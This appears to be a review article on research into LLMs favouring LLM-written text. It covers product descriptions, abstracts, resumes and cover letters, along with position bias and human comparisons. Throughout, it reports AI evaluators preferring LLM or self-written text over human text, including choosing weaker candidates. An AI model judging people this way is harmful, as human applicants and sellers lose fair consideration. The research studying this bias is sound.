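Suppose a model picks the first item 80% of the time whatever the texts contain, and in the other 20% of cases picks the LLM text nine times out of ten. Because the LLM text comes first in half the pairs, the model picks it 40 times out of 100 for its position and another 18 times for its content. The total of 58% looks like a slight preference, even though the model picked the LLM text in 90% of the choices that depended on content.

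The authors conclude that some models may be more biased than the results suggest, but that follows only if the 90% would also apply to the other choices. A model may choose by position mainly when it barely distinguishes between the two texts, in which case 58% is the fairer figure.

In the runs where Żatuchin could check, position determined the choice for between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Excluding those items changed the LLM text's share by about 15 percentage points on average and by 42 in one case. In one run, GPT-3.5 instead favored the second position, choosing the second film summary about nine times in ten. The figure for any single pair of models is therefore much less reliable than the averages.

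### Whether the preference is a bias

Both descriptions in a pair are of the same product, and the model is asked to recommend a product, not a piece of writing. The authors argue that a model that favors the LLM-described product is treating prose style as evidence about the product, which is normally a mistake. They accept that style might carry some information about quality, but say it should then influence people too, so people's choices set a plausible upper limit on how much of the preference is justified.

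Much depends on 13 people hired through an online job board. The authors call this test preliminary and its findings "not definitive", and they call for larger tests. Their way of counting answers may also have slightly widened the gap between the human and LLM results. In the 2024 preprint of *AI-AI Bias*, the human assistants chose GPT-4's abstract 167 times and the human one 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. The preprint reports this as 60% for GPT-4, but leaving out the undecided answers, as the researchers did for the LLMs, would make it 65%. For GPT-4's product descriptions, the same correction only raises the human figure from 28% to 30%.

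Other tests of human readers fit the result for papers. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers who didn't know how the abstracts were written showed no significant preference among human-written, LLM-edited and LLM-written ones. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that an LLM had improved, especially for clarity. Neither study is evidence about the product result, where the gap is largest.

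The bias could also come from the people. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 study in global health, human raters favored answers by other humans more strongly than GPT-5 or Gemini favored answers from their own model families. If people have a similar bias when they shop, it explains part of the product gap.

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that human texts, especially by amateurs, may be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), including Böhm, answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that shops often hire professionals to write descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. Yu also suggested that LLMs, having learned to write effectively, may just be rewarding effective writing. Kulveit and colleagues replied that "effective" has little meaning unless it refers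 to people, and that if LLM prose works better on LLMs than on human readers, that is the problem the study set out to find. This is a good answer for products, where people preferred the human text, but a weaker one for papers and films.

The exchange doesn't mention that the product request in the preprint required the model to pick one product even if they were more or less identical. The model therefore had little besides the writing to go on. The experiment shows which description LLMs favor when products are nearly identical, but not how much better a human-described product would have to be for the model to choose it.

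### What the models respond to

The authors don't know what causes the preference. They suspect a halo effect, in which LLM-style prose makes a model more favorable to whatever the prose describes. They also say human texts may sometimes contain signs of the writer's race, class or nationality, which LLM texts lack, so the bias against humans could partly be a familiar social prejudice.

Yu argued that the models were probably reacting to style rather than the author's identity. Kulveit and colleagues largely accepted this as a possible description, but defended identity as a useful way to think about the design. They said that a reaction to style would still be an error and would harm people just as much.

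Later evidence favors style as the explanation. Żatuchin tested whether each model gave its own writing an extra advantage, beyond that writing's general appeal and the model's general preference for LLM text. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the test would almost certainly have detected an advantage of 5 points. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, so they seem to have similar preferences. Żatuchin declares a competing interest, since he runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

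Labels don't produce a preference for AI authors either. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), AI models judging literary style chose AI text about half the time when it had no label, about 40% of the time when it was correctly labeled, and just over 60% of the time when the label attributed it to a human. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, 2026) also found that eight LLMs rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when asked to bet on one of the two, the models disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had performed worse.

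For products, the models may be favoring an advertising style. In an exploratory study in *Advertising to Agents* (2026), all five models favored sales copy over neutral descriptions of software tools. The preprint includes a partial test of this explanation. GPT-4 chose its own descriptions 88% of the time when the prompt used to write them asked for an attractive advertisement, and 87% when it asked only for a product listing. The preference therefore doesn't depend on an explicit request to advertise, though LLMs may write promotional listings without one.

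### Hiring and newer models

All five models are now old. The closest follow-up on somewhat newer models is *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang. They took 2,245 resumes from before LLMs were in wide use and had nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, write a new opening summary for each resume based on the rest of it. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

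They measured bias as the rate at which a model chose its own text minus the rate at which it chose the human text. After they adjusted for features such as length and tone, the gap was 67–82 percentage points for most models and 28 points or less for the three smallest. A gap of 82 points means a model chose its own text 91% of the time. Eighteen people also judged samples of the pairs, and the three models in that test consistently chose their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better.

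The LLM text in these pairs was always written by the model judging it, so the test can't distinguish self-preference from a general preference for LLM text. Comparisons between models gave mixed results. Before any adjustment for quality, GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points, which is hard to explain as self-preference.

Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each with one summary written by a human and another by the screening model, and the model chose four for interviews. They report that the AI versions were 23–60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. Their chart plots the difference between the two groups' selection rates, so these figures appear to be percentage points, and the relative advantage would be larger.

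Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's gap to 30. The voting result is less impressive than it looks, because even two extra voters choosing at random would halve the gap.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the letters from 1 to 10. The scorers broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters, and measurable features of the text, such as closeness to the job advertisement, explained the scores nearly as well as knowing which model wrote the letter. Some models also favored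 their own letters.

When the scorers also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. This suggests that the tie-breaking setup in Böhm's study exaggerates the effect style would have on decisions made with more information. But in the worst pairing of models, about two of 25 stronger candidates still lost their places to weaker ones whose letters were better liked. AI wrote all the letters, so the study doesn't estimate how human writers would fare.

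Several other studies do compare human and LLM text:

- In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge gave every AI-written story a perfect score for originality, far out of line with human judges.
- In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), LLMs preferred LLM-written summaries to human ones, including summaries by other models.
- In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, from 2026, openly available models preferred model-written German clinical text and were strongly affected by position.
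- In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers gave LLM-authored papers higher scores. People who checked 15 pairs chose the human paper 57% of the time and the LLM paper 33%, but the researchers had picked pairs with especially large score differences.

None of these repeats the original product test, but they make it likely that models other than the original five share the preference. The even split on literary style suggests that the preference doesn't extend to every kind of writing.

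### Two scenarios

*AI-AI Bias* describes two ways in which the bias could harm people. In the more conservative scenario, LLMs remain assistants that help companies and institutions sort through large numbers of pitches. If the assistants favor LLM prose, people have to pay for a good model to get a fair hearing, which the paper calls a "gate tax". Those who can't pay fall behind.

The cover-letter study gives this some support. Two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop came last when the scorers also saw the CV. But the tax need not be high, because GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, came second when the scorers saw only the letters.

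In the more speculative scenario, AI agents trade on their own account and their owners keep the best models to themselves, so people can't pay to get around the bias. The agents gradually come to deal mainly with one another, and each deal people lose leaves them with less capital and fewer contacts for the next one. A classic objection from economics is that prejudice is expensive, so competition should drive out biased firms. The authors reply that discrimination can persist in more realistic models of markets. Their experiment involved no repeated trading, so this scenario is based on economic theory and not on their data.

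### The preprint and Böhm's part

The 2024 preprint had no film test, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote texts for it. Its authors called the evidence of discrimination inconclusive for papers, because people also liked GPT-4's abstracts. The subtitle changed from LLMs favoring "their own" content in 2024 to LLMs favoring communications by LLMs in 2025, which better fits the later evidence of a shared taste.

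The journal version's author-contribution statement credits Böhm, along with Laurito, Davis and Gavenčiak, with contributing "new reagents/analytic tools", which in a study like this one means software. It doesn't list her under designing or performing the research, analyzing the data or writing the paper. The preprint of *AI-AI Bias* marks Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and Kulveit as equal contributors, but not Böhm or Gavenčiak. So her part was probably InterLab and related code. She put her name to the arguments about discrimination, but they more likely came from her co-authors.
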